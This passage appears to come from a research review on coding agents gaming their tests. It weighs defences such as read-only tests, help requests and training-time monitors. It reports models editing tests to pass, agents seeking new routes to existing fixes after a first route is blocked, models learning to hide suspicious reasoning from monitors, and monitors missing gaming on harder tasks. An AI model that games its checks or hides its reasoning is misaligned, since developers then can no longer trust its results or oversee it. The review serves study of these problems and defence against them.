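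The simplest defence is to use tests the agent can't edit, and there is little reason to leave it out. The benchmark in *Multi-step SWE* (2026) copies the agent's work to a separate environment and runs the tests there. Most of its tests also recheck features from earlier steps, so an agent can't usually pass a new step by breaking old work. Zhong and colleagues found that making tests read-only kept scores on fair tasks high. It was particularly effective for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly gamed the tests by changing them, and less effective for GPT-5 and o3, which also had other ways of gaming them.

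Developers can also give a model an alternative to gaming. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by asking for human help, GPT-5's gaming rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate on one set of short problems from 92% to 1%. But instructions are unreliable. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR results in which a model gamed its task in 80% of attempts, and in 95% when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended.

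### Do stronger tests reduce gaming or hide it?

The best evidence that stronger checks reduce gaming comes from the Qwen team. During training, a monitor checked everything the model did and penalised attempts that used suspicious shortcuts. On three benchmarks, the average share of attempts that passed with such a shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the model trained without the monitor.

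Stricter conditions also lower inflated scores. Claude Opus 4.8's score on one benchmark fell from 91.16% to 82.03% when Cursor, a coding-tool company, restricted access to known fixes. In a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero reports general agreement that making tests harder to exploit reduces gaming.

The opposing view is that gaming shifts to forms the tests can't detect. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding their checks. Rogero describes agents that looked for another way to find existing solutions after developers blocked the first. He also reports that penalising models for suspicious reasoning can teach them to hide that reasoning and keep gaming.

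More complicated tasks also make gaming harder to spot. AI monitors caught 86–89% of the gaming in Zhong and colleagues' short problems, but only 42–65% in their tasks from real projects. Gabor and colleagues found that newer Claude models gamed the study's problems less, but could not rule out that the behaviour had moved to harder tasks.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues ran an experiment that gives some support to each side. They added tests of combined features to the visible set. The gap between visible and held-out scores shrank from 35 points to 9 for the database task, grew by 25 points for the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. They suggest that better tests help when an agent can do the work but lacks the right feedback, and can make things worse when the work is too hard for it.

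It is also unclear whether more capable models will game tests less. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues found smaller gaps for stronger models, while Cursor found more reward hacking in newer models, except for GPT models. Zhong and colleagues generally found higher rates in more capable models, but lower rates in newer Claude models than in an older one.

Both sides are probably right about different checks. If a check accepts only correct answers, as a sound proof checker does for a SAT solver, a program can't pass by returning wrong ones. If a check accepts some wrong answers, training can steer a model towards them, and the measured rate of gaming may fall while the real rate doesn't. The Qwen team's figures have this weakness, because the team used the same kind of monitor to penalise gaming and to measure it. The team regularly reviewed new attempts and added the shortcuts it found to the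 monitor, but any shortcut it missed would count as honest work.

Even an exact check can contain a bug, and a model may learn to exploit it during training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* therefore recommends fuzzing the checker before training. To measure whether gaming has fallen, developers also need a different check that they did not use to train the model or choose between its versions.
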